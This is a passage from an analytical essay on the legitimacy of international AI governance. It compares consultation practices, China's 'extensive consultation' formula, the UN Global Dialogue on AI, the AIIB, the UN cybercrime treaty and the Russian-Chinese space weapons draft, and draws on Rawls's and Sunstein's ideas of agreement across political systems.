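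A more cynical objection is that governments can stage dialogue. The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren coined the term "authoritarian deliberation" for the way Chinese officials consult citizens on particular policies without giving up any power over the outcome. Such consultation can improve a policy, as it seems to have done with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, but it can also make a government look more open than it is.

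Democracies and the UN also stage dialogue. At a UN summit in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the organisation could offer the global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

The risk that a dialogue is staged is a reason to check whether it is real, but it doesn't show that rules can be legitimate without dialogue. Outsiders can compare the first draft with the final text, see whether officials replied to objections, and find out what happened to the people who objected most strongly. A body that publishes none of this gives outsiders no reason to count its consultations in its favour.

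The best argument against waiting for dialogue is that some risks are urgent. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Baerbock made a similar point about children's safety, saying governments need not wait for all 193 UN members to agree on a common framework. AI abilities now change within months, so a rule that takes five years of consultation may regulate systems that nobody uses any more.

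Urgency can justify making a rule before consulting everyone it affects, but the consultation still has to follow. In 1987 two dozen states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out because the treaty would have raised their costs to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries switch chemicals, and both soon joined. The early rule did some good, and the later bargaining made it nearly universal. An AI body could also act first and consult later by giving an emergency rule an expiry date and renewing it only after hearing from outsiders. Without an expiry date, any government that wants to avoid consultation has an incentive to call its rules urgent.

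### Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits

Chinese diplomats respond to the demand for dialogue with the formula *gongshang, gongjian, gongxiang*, officially translated as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". More literally, it means discussing, building and sharing together. China's leaders first used it for the Belt and Road in the mid-2010s and now apply it to global governance generally.

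Only the first phrase of the formula concerns dialogue. "Joint contribution" is about who supplies the money, land and labour, and "shared benefits" is a promise about results, so it appeals to output legitimacy. Suppose China and Zambia plan a data centre near Lusaka. Under the formula, the two governments should choose the site together, Zambia might provide land and electricity while China provides chips, and both should get computing time. The formula doesn't require either government to consult a farmer who grazes cattle on the site, so whether anyone does depends on Zambian law and politics.

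The practice mostly fits this reading. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as stressing that countries should be the only actors in international cooperation on AI. About 40 states, mainly from the global South, took part in its workshops, but the complete list was never made public. A related group on training and infrastructure drew representatives of around 100 states. This is a lot of consultation between governments, though it is odd to call it extensive without disclosing everyone who took part.

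In July 2026 China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products independently without being coerced into taking sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This right would help a small country caught between American and Chinese suppliers, but because it belongs to the country, it would not help a citizen who disagrees with her ministry's choice. China's 2025 action plan goes further than the 2023 text by inviting companies and researchers to take part in governance.

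The formula is therefore a promise of dialogue between members and, because China presents its projects as open to all, with outside states. It contains very little about affected people.

### The 118 countries in none of seven initiatives

The evidence that Western-led bodies neglect outside states comes mostly from one count. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, examined which countries had endorsed six AI initiatives outside the UN system and which had helped to draft a seventh, the Council of Europe's convention. The six were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

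Of the UN's 193 members, 118 took part in none. The UN's regional groups fared very differently:

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

The other famous figure from this count is that only seven countries took part in all seven initiatives. No more than seven could have, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and the G7 has seven member countries. The larger figure also depends on the sample, which leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation, adopted by nearly every state, and China's 2023 initiative. If the count covered BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and WAICO instead, Canada and Japan would be among the countries that took part in none.

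Even so, the regional pattern is too strong to be an artefact. A country can also be in the count without much influence, as it may have endorsed a text that others wrote. Okolo and Raji criticise this in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), arguing that such countries should help to originate agreements, not merely sign them afterwards. The Council of Europe did somewhat better than most. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the convention were Latin American, but none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

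Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) still uses the figure of 118, and cites a separate index in which only 6 of 40 surveyed countries had signed all five of the main AI safety declarations.

The figure of 118 is probably out of date, however. Governments issued the New Delhi Declaration at an AI summit in India in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that three more countries joined within days. Only 75 countries had taken part in any of the original seven initiatives, so even if all 75 signed in New Delhi, about 14 of the 118 that had taken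 part in none must have signed too. Including the declaration would therefore lower the count to about 104 or fewer. The United States and China both endorsed it, which was easier because it contains no concrete commitments.

### Governments alone, or governments and everyone else

The dispute over dialogue with affected people began before AI, with the internet, which engineers, companies and universities ran largely without governments. States alone decide in an intergovernmental process, while in a multistakeholder process companies, researchers and civil society groups decide with them or at least help shape the outcome.

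The UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no negotiations, has been contested since 2005. Several governments have repeatedly asked for a separate track there. According to DENIC's review, opponents fear that such a track could turn the Forum into an intergovernmental organisation with power to negotiate. In December 2025 the UN settled on a compromise that gives governments an important role in the Forum's discussions and asks them to talk more with others.

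BRICS and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes human rights online, brought the same dispute to AI in mid-2025 when each issued a declaration. Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa (2025) compared the two declarations for Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian research group, in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*.

| Subject | BRICS | Freedom Online Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | Governments lead and cooperate with others | Calls for active participation and names forums where it should happen |
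| Human rights | Less prominent than digital sovereignty and development | Central, with risk assessments and due diligence by companies |
| Disinformation | Public institutions monitor and correct it | Emphasis on protecting free expression |
| Role of the UN | Central, but without details | Wants the UN human rights office involved in new AI bodies |

Rodrigues and colleagues note that Brazil tried to involve civil society more while it chaired BRICS that year, and suggest that BRICS could learn from the Freedom Online Coalition's practice. The camps also overlap more than their texts suggest, since Kenya belongs to the Coalition and has signed the WAICO agreement.

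Multistakeholder processes favour whoever can afford to attend, a weakness their supporters sometimes play down. Rodrigues and colleagues point to travel costs and visas, and note that diplomats settle much of the business in corridors. A large American company can send ten people to every meeting in Geneva, while a Zambian patients' group may struggle to send one.

A commitment to invite "stakeholders" also doesn't specify which ones. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Stokel-Walker, it has no members from civil society or universities, and an open letter argued that state and corporate perspectives alone should not shape AI governance. Western critics could easily have attacked the same commission if a non-Western coalition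 had set it up.

### What raises legitimacy in the public's eyes

To test whether dialogue makes people see a body as legitimate, researchers usually run a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents different descriptions of the same body. Because the assignment is random, differences in their answers can be attributed to the descriptions. A common version, the conjoint experiment, randomly combines several features in each description so that researchers can separate the effect of each. For example, if respondents choose an imaginary AI body 54 per cent of the time when it consults citizens and 46 per cent when it does not, consultation has an effect of eight percentage points, averaged over the body's other features.

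Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer ran survey experiments on climate negotiations for *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (2013). People saw the negotiations as more legitimate when civil society groups took part alongside governments. This supports dialogue with affected people, or at least with groups that claim to speak for them.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran a larger comparison in four countries on different continents. They described economic, security and climate bodies to respondents, varying both how the bodies made decisions and what they achieved. The descriptions of procedure and performance each included democratic, technocratic and fairness-related qualities. For example, a respondent might read that a body let people participate,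 relied on experts or treated everyone impartially. Procedure and performance both raised perceived legitimacy, and all three types of quality mattered. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security and, especially, climate bodies.

A coalition therefore can't assume that people will overlook a closed process because the results are good, and a body that achieves nothing can't rely on an open process to make it legitimate. Expertise and fairness raised legitimacy as well as participation, so a body with unelected members might win some public trust by being competent and impartial.

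Studies of AI point the same way, though they ask slightly different questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries with varied political and economic systems. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international governance to national. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Respondents considered American dominance in AI very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably, but they preferred governance by multinational bodies and by partnerships between governments and companies.

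People can like international governance in general and distrust a particular international body, so these findings do not show how Americans or Kenyans would rate WAICO. Lünich and Starke (2026) reviewed surveys from many countries and found that people's judgments depend on how transparent, fair and accountable they think AI governance is, and on how well it performs. The judgments also vary with culture, values and trust in institutions, and experts and affected groups often disagree with the general public. A more direct test would describe an AI body to survey respondents, randomly vary how many of its members hold free elections and whether it consults the public, and compare the effects of the two changes. This would still measure only perceived legitimacy.

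### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN tried to provide all three kinds of dialogue in one place. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The mandate covers governments and "all relevant stakeholders" but includes no power to make rules.

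The United States was the main sceptic. A month after the Assembly set up the Dialogue, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Even if all 75 countries that belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives in the 2024 count came, about 88 of the 118 that belonged to none must have come too. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also took part, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. The organisers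 vetted non-government delegates in advance.

Secretary-General Guterres opened the session by calling for a global system to govern AI and proposing a pledge on child safety. Jia spoke for China. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth, and the European Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The United States kept its presence modest by sending an adviser instead of a minister.

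It is unclear whether the delegates held a dialogue or merely took turns speaking. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, remarks that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and looks for common ground in the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The split was not simply between democracies and autocracies, since Japan belongs to the G7 and the Group of 77 includes many elected governments. The post identifies access to AI technology as the one theme on which the participants might deliver commitments.

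Over 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions during the preparations. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). People who write to the UN are not a representative sample of the public, but participants in the seven-country experiment also preferred safety, which suggests that this view may not be unusual. If so, governments that talk only to one another, elected or not, will tend to underrate a concern that many of their citizens have.

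The session produced no treaty, vote or negotiated text. An institute at New York University had hoped in January that the Dialogue would lead to a roadmap for AI governance. Instead, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary of where they saw views converging. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points: AI holds promise for development if countries can build capacity; gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills persist; AI governance must protect human rights, particularly children's; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute any of these, though the third includes human rights, which the summarized statements often left out.

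According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups thanked the organisers for their openness. They also asked for help with visas for participants from the global South, speaking slots for civil society in the plenary, confirmation of speakers at least two weeks ahead, and a way for people who cannot take the floor to contribute. These small requests show that attending was far from having a say.

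Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting at which policy experts were divided over Geneva. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. It is the last under the existing mandate, and the General Assembly is expected to decide in autumn 2027 whether the Dialogue continues.

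## What happened to earlier rules and bodies begun outside the West

The UN's Dialogue made no rules and WAICO has yet to issue any, so older cases give better evidence of how governments treat rules begun outside the West. China and Russia jointly drafted a ban on weapons in space in 2008. China proposed a development bank in 2013, and Russia started UN talks on a cybercrime treaty in 2019. Voters have no realistic chance of removing either government, and the United States opposed all three proposals at the start. The bank has 111 members and 96 countries have signed the cybercrime treaty, but governments never began to negotiate the space ban.

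### A Chinese-led bank with European shareholders

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) lends money for projects such as railways, power lines and water systems. When Xi Jinping proposed it, Asia needed far more of these than existing lenders could finance. Russell notes that the Asian Development Bank had put the need at $8 trillion for 2010 to 2020. Developing countries also wanted more say at the World Bank. In a discussion published by Georgetown University, one speaker said that India, Türkiye and others had grown quickly without gaining matching votes there, and that reforms often stalled because they needed approval from the US Congress.

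The Obama administration urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, doubting that it would meet existing standards on corruption, the environment and workers' rights. Britain joined anyway in March 2015, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea followed within weeks. Fifty of the 57 founding countries signed the treaty that June. The other seven, including Denmark and South Africa, were still awaiting domestic approval, according to AJOT's *China to hold some veto powers in new Asian bank*.

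The newcomers joined before the treaty was final, and the terms changed. Early plans had China supplying up to half of the capital, but it ended up with about 30 per cent of the capital and 26.06 per cent of the votes. China's share of the votes is smaller than its share of the capital partly because the *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Articles of Agreement* (2015), as published in China Daily, divides 12 per cent of all votes equally among the members. With 111 members, each gets about 0.11 per cent of the vote in addition to the votes based on its shares.

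China had said it would forgo a veto at the AIIB, as tralac reported, but its voting share still gives it one. Major decisions, such as choosing the president, need the support of two-thirds of the members, holding three-quarters of the votes. ETV Bharat's *FM Sitharaman Meets AIIB President, Suggests Expansion Of Financing Beyond Physical Infra* (2026) gives China's share as 26.54 per cent, so the other members' combined 73.46 per cent falls short. China cannot veto individual loans, as the Center for Global Development points out. These need a simple majority, and even China, India and Russia together have only about 40 per cent of the votes.

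Other members can block major decisions too. In 2023 the bank's OECD members held 31.3 per cent of the votes, enough to do so if they all voted the same way. They have less weight on the board, where members from outside the region elect only three of the twelve directors. The United States has a comparable veto at the World Bank, where it holds about 16 per cent of the votes and amending the founding treaty takes 85 per cent. Critics who think China's veto makes the AIIB illegitimate need to explain why the American one is acceptable. One possible answer is that American voters can remove their government, but this does little for a borrower in Bangladesh, who can remove neither government.

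The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) adopted environmental and social rules in 2016, modelled on those of older lenders, and revised them in 2021 after a public consultation. It has also financed more than 130 projects jointly with other development banks, according to AIIB (2026), so a second institution has also checked many of its loans.

Its record on complaints is much weaker. In 2018 the bank set up a mechanism for people who believe a project has harmed them. Devex's *AIIB updates grievance rules, winning cautious civil society optimism* reports that no complaint had been found eligible since the bank opened in 2016. *AIIB new accountability mechanism policy launches* (2026), by the campaign group Recourse, calls this exceptional among the major development banks. This is partly because people affected by a jointly financed project often have to complain to the partner bank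 instead. Revised rules took effect in January 2026, and campaigners described them as progress but not enough.

### The charge of Communist Party control

Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran the bank's communications, resigned in June 2023 and left China. He said members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada halts activity at Asian development bank, looks to review its membership* (2023) reported that Canada froze its dealings with the bank the same day and the bank called the allegations "categorically false".

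The bank's general counsel then led an internal review with ten staff members, who interviewed more than thirty people. AIIB (2023) reported no evidence of improper influence and blamed Pickard's management for conflicts in his department. Pickard had declined an interview and had not sent a promised written statement by the time the bank published its findings. He replied that a review without outside counsel had little credibility (Marszalek, 2023).

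The review is weak evidence against Pickard's main charge. The investigators worked for the bank they were investigating, had twelve days, and acknowledged that they could not consult all staff. They relied heavily on minutes and grievance files, which would be unlikely to mention an informal understanding between party members. Pickard's evidence is also thin, because it is mostly what he says he saw. According to the Western Standard, he told Canadian members of parliament that taking documents out of the bank would have put him at serious risk.

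The strongest evidence for the bank's independence is that it put all its activities relating to Russia on hold in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. This probably displeased at least one of its largest shareholders. Beijing has never condemned the invasion, so a bank that took orders from Beijing would have had little reason to do this. But the bank may also have feared for its credit rating and its access to Western capital markets. Pickard told the parliamentarians that officials later discussed letting Russian firms bid for contracts.

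Canada's response shows that an elected government can add some democratic oversight to an international body, but only within limits. Its parliament had approved the purchase of shares in the bank in 2017, and a minister could suspend participation within hours. A parliamentary committee later questioned the whistleblower in public. In December 2023, the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada consulting with international partners to further review the Asian Infrastructure Investment* announced a wider review of the bank's governance, safeguards and work culture. The department has since refused to release the results of its internal review of the allegations, according to the Western Standard, and Canada still owns about US$159 million in shares. Canadian officials had discussed the matter with Australia, Germany, Sweden and Britain, all of which were still members in January 2026.

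That month Zou Jiayi, a former senior official in China's finance ministry, became the bank's president. In *I Fled Beijing’s AIIB Alleging CCP Influence*, Pickard says the appointment vindicates him because Zou had held senior posts in a political advisory body that the party uses to build support beyond its own ranks. The appointment is reasonable evidence of how much control China has over the presidency, but it provides little evidence about how the staff choose loans. Similarly, the World Bank's president has always been an American whom Washington nominated.

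Good Authority reports that countries trading less with China typically receive more money from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, other things being equal. This is evidence against the bank rewarding China's closest partners, though some research on its lending disagrees. India, a rival that has a border dispute with China, has been the bank's largest borrower and is its second-largest shareholder.

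The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) has approved more than 400 projects and plans to double its annual financing to about $20 billion by 2030, according to Ren and Zhou (2026) in *AIIB to boost infrastructure connectivity via scaled-up financing*, an interview with Zou for Chinese state media. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2022) estimate in *Supporting Information for The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* that the AIIB's founding members have taken on fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects since it opened. They attribute the change to the borrowers rather than the World Bank, which suggests that some governments preferred to borrow elsewhere once they could.

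### Russia's cybercrime treaty

Before 2019 the main treaty on cybercrime was the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Countries outside Europe can join it, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties. Russia never joined, objecting that the convention allowed cross-border investigations without respect for sovereignty.

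In December 2019 Russia asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a new cybercrime treaty, with support from China, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and others that the Lowy Institute describes as "hardly bastions for protecting rights online". The Assembly agreed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions and most democracies voting against. Five years later it adopted the finished treaty without a vote.

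Part of the change was procedural. In 2021 the Assembly decided that the negotiating committee would need a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The 60 opponents were therefore nearly numerous enough to block any text, and Russia could not rely on the simple majority that had started the talks. More than 150 countries took part, along with over 160 organisations, companies and academic bodies, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), an article supporting the treaty.

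The treaty's text also changed during the talks. Midway through them, *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* (Bannelier 2023) described governments' disagreements over what counted as cybercrime and how far the treaty should protect human rights. Russia wanted to cover a wide range of offences committed with computers, but the final list is short and includes hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The treaty's title was also a compromise, according to Just Security, because Russia objected to the word "cybercrime".

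The most important addition is a clause stating that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights, including free expression and peaceful assembly. Iran asked the committee to delete it at the last session, in August 2024. Delegates refused by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia and India were among the 23. Lawfare concluded that Russia had won diplomatic credit for sponsoring a treaty but failed to get "a squarely authoritarian convention".

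Critics were not satisfied, mainly because governments can use the treaty to share electronic evidence about any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could, for example, ask the Netherlands for a journalist's emails. The Dutch authorities may refuse if they have substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish her for her political opinions. But the treaty leaves that judgment to them, and a government with similar laws might hand the emails over. The journalist might never learn of the request.

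For this reason the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, argues in *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025) that Russia and China are using the UN as legal cover for repression. Governments in the Freedom Online Coalition also warned, in a joint statement signed by the United States and quoted by CEPA, that the treaty could become a tool of "domestic and transnational repression". CEPA finds it strange that American law enforcement officials had negotiated the treaty.

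### What the Western signatures show

In October 2025, 72 states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Britain, France, Australia and the EU were among the first to sign, and Germany, Canada, India, Norway and the Netherlands followed in 2026. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that the convention had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, including two-thirds of the EU's member states but not the United States.

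The Global Initiative takes the range of signatures in Hanoi as evidence that the governments most suspicious of the treaty now worry less about it. That is plausible for some of them, but a government can sign a treaty because it is useful without believing that its sponsors or its future conference have any right to tell it what to do. Indonesia lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling in 2025, and The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) stresses that under older arrangements police can wait months or years for evidence from abroad. Those losses and delays are good reasons to join, whatever a government thinks of Russia.

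Full consent comes with ratification rather than signature, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty, which needs forty ratifications to take effect. None of the three is a democracy, so no voters have yet had a chance to punish a government for accepting it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* also records that all three opted out of the clause that would let another party take them to the International Court of Justice over their compliance, though such opt-outs are common in UN treaties.

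A better sign of perceived legitimacy would be deference, as when a government follows a decision it dislikes because it thinks the body had the right to make it. The treaty is not in force, so governments have not had a chance to show any. Western governments' actions since signing suggest they are not inclined to defer. Russia and China already want a supplementary protocol that would add new crimes, and the Western signatories are trying to slow it down.

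China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, and could hold companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). Russia's covers extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all for other harmful acts. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand argue that new offences need evidence of a gap in existing law. Governments will discuss a protocol again in January 2027, but the convention's conference can't adopt one until the convention has sixty parties.

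Governments also failed in January 2026 to agree on how campaign groups and other outsiders may take part in the conference that will oversee the treaty. The conference may therefore be more closed than the negotiation, whose openness made the text acceptable, and rights groups may lose some of the considerable access they had once police forces start using the treaty.

### The space weapons draft

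The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. To close this gap, Russia and China submitted a draft treaty in February 2008 to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 65 states that decides by consensus. The draft would have barred states from placing any weapons in space and from threatening or using force against other countries' satellites. Russia and China submitted a revised version in 2014.

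The United States objected mainly that the draft had no system for checking compliance and did not ban ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Checking compliance matters because any satellite that can manoeuvre close to another could ram it. China had tested a ground-launched missile on its own weather satellite in January 2007, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. Critics therefore suspected that the draft would restrict possible American systems but not China's and Russia's missiles.

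The sponsors reasonably argued for agreeing on the ban first and adding verification later, because inspecting objects in orbit is difficult and expensive. The 1967 treaty also lacks an inspection system for orbit. The United States gave grounds for suspicion too, when its navy shot down a failing American satellite days after the draft appeared. But the revised text of 2014 still left verification for later and still allowed countries to build and test ground-launched missiles, and Russia used one to destroy its own satellite in 2021.

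In December 2014, 126 states voted for a Russian resolution in the General Assembly that urged the Conference to start work on the basis of the revised draft. Four voted against and 46 abstained. The Strategist's opinion article *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* says that the draft has had few takers and that even countries in favour of binding rules did not support it, which is right about the outcome but understates the support. Many governments liked the idea, or at least saw no harm in voting for it, but the vote gave them no way to overcome a single objection in Geneva.

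Western governments later had more success with a narrower proposal. In 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with Russia and China opposed, to call on states to stop destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites. The two votes suggest that a specific limit on behaviour that others can observe is easier to support than a broad ban that nobody can check. They do not show that most states preferred Western leadership, because the 2022 resolution was a political commitment, far weaker than a treaty.

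### What went with acceptance

| | Infrastructure bank | Cybercrime convention | Space weapons draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | China | Russia | Russia and China |
| Negotiation | 57 founding countries | More than 150 countries | Never began |
| Outsiders' voting power | OECD members can block major decisions together | One vote each, with a two-thirds threshold | No vote on the text |
| Material benefits | Loans, contracts | Faster access to evidence | Few for most states |
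| Safeguards | Lending rules, complaints mechanism from 2018 | Human rights clauses, right to refuse requests | No verification |
| Result by December 2026 | 111 members | 96 signatures, 3 ratifications | No treaty |

Neither of the successful projects required members to share democratic values. Both offered democracies procedures they already knew from the World Bank or earlier UN treaties, and enough votes to protect themselves. This supports the view that a coalition can win wide acceptance without a shared commitment to democratic accountability, but it does not show that the resulting rules are legitimate in the stronger sense that they ought to be obeyed. Britain, Germany and France joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank before it had a complaints mechanism, and they stayed even though the mechanism, once created, accepted no complaints for years. They apparently did not require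 a working remedy for people harmed by the bank's projects.

Acceptance may also be part of the reason negotiations are open. Britain and Germany could help shape the bank because they had decided to join it, while the space draft stayed a Russian and Chinese text because the United States refused to negotiate on it. Nobody knows whether Russia and China would have accepted verification if serious talks had started. Unlike the bank, WAICO had no OECD countries among its founders.

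Three cases cannot show which of these features mattered. If each of the four features in the middle rows of the table is either present or absent, they can combine in sixteen ways. The cases cover only two of these, because the bank and the convention have all four features and the space draft has none. Any one of the features might explain the different outcomes, or the subject itself might, since governments guard military secrets in space more closely than railway plans. The cases are also biased towards proposals that became well known, because few people study those that failed early. The bank also gives its members money, which a body that only writes AI rules would not.

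India has refused to join the Belt and Road, which works through bilateral deals with China, but it helped found the AIIB, where it has votes and a board seat. Both offered money, so money alone cannot explain the difference. Indian officials have described the choice as between "consultative processes" and "more unilateral decisions", according to the Center for Global Development's *Assessing the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*. But the votes may not have been decisive, because one of the Belt and Road's main routes runs through a part of Kashmir that India claims.

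## How countries with different political systems can share AI institutions

India and China share a development bank even though they dispute a border and only India lets voters remove the government. Governments accept common rules for different reasons, and the reason affects how long the rules are likely to last. Philosophers and legal theorists distinguish three kinds of arrangement: a truce; an agreement on rules without agreement on why they are right; and a consensus in which each party supports the same principles for its own moral reasons.

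### Truces, shared rules and shared principles

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls calls a truce a *modus vivendi*. His example is Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win, and either side would have stopped once it was strong enough.

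A truce over AI would work in the same way. Suppose two rival powers refrain from using AI to attack each other's electricity grids, and that an attack would bring a gain of 10 while retaliation would do damage of 30. If the victim can retaliate with probability p, attacking is worthwhile only when 10 is greater than 30p, so p must be below one-third. If better defences cut the chance of retaliation from a half to a quarter, attacking becomes worthwhile and the truce loses its basis, even though neither government has changed its mind about anything else.

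The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) how people often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on, or even discussing, the general theory behind it. One legislator may want to protect a bird because God made it and another because it eats the insects that ruin crops, and both can vote for the same law. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people endorse an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires.

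In Rawls's overlapping consensus, each group supports the same principles for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. A Catholic may support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Both would keep the principle even if either became strong enough to abolish it.

An overlapping consensus is therefore the most stable of these arrangements, and a truce the least. But Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy. Governments that disagree about whether rulers should answer to voters have no such consensus on that question, though they come close to one on slavery and genocide, at least in public. Shared principles can also give way under pressure. In 2025, fear of Russia led five democracies (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) to give notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines,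 though they presumably still believed that mines maim civilians.

For most AI rules, governments can realistically agree on the rule but not on the reasons for it. Such an agreement is more stable than a truce if each government has a domestic reason to follow the rule, because a shift in the balance of power doesn't remove that reason. But each government will follow the rule only when its own reason applies. A ministry that reports AI accidents to avoid a diplomatic crisis may hide those that would only embarrass it. Rawls thought a truce could slowly turn into a consensus as people saw the rules work and came to value them, though in Europe's religious conflicts this took generations.

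### What ninety countries endorsed in New Delhi

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 is the broadest recent agreement across political systems. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes every G7 country, Ukraine, and 19 of the 37 named signatories of WAICO, among them China, Russia and Iran.

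The governments could all do so because it requires so little of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. They mostly "take note of" initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that commits nobody to anything, and promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". They do not mention human rights, privacy, surveillance or accountability. They use "democratic" and "democratizing" only to describe wider access to AI resources.

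The declaration reverses Sunstein's idea, since its endorsers agree on abstractions and leave the particulars open. They all support "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", but a Chinese regulator may consider a chatbot trustworthy if it never undermines the ruling party, and a Norwegian regulator if it answers questions about the government accurately. Both would be acting consistently with the text. Because a government can hardly break the declaration, its survival will be weak evidence that the endorsers can live under common rules. The Trusted AI Commons, one of the declaration's projects, is more promising. It will collect testing tools and benchmarks, and engineers from rival countries could start to agree on particulars there.

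### The United States and China

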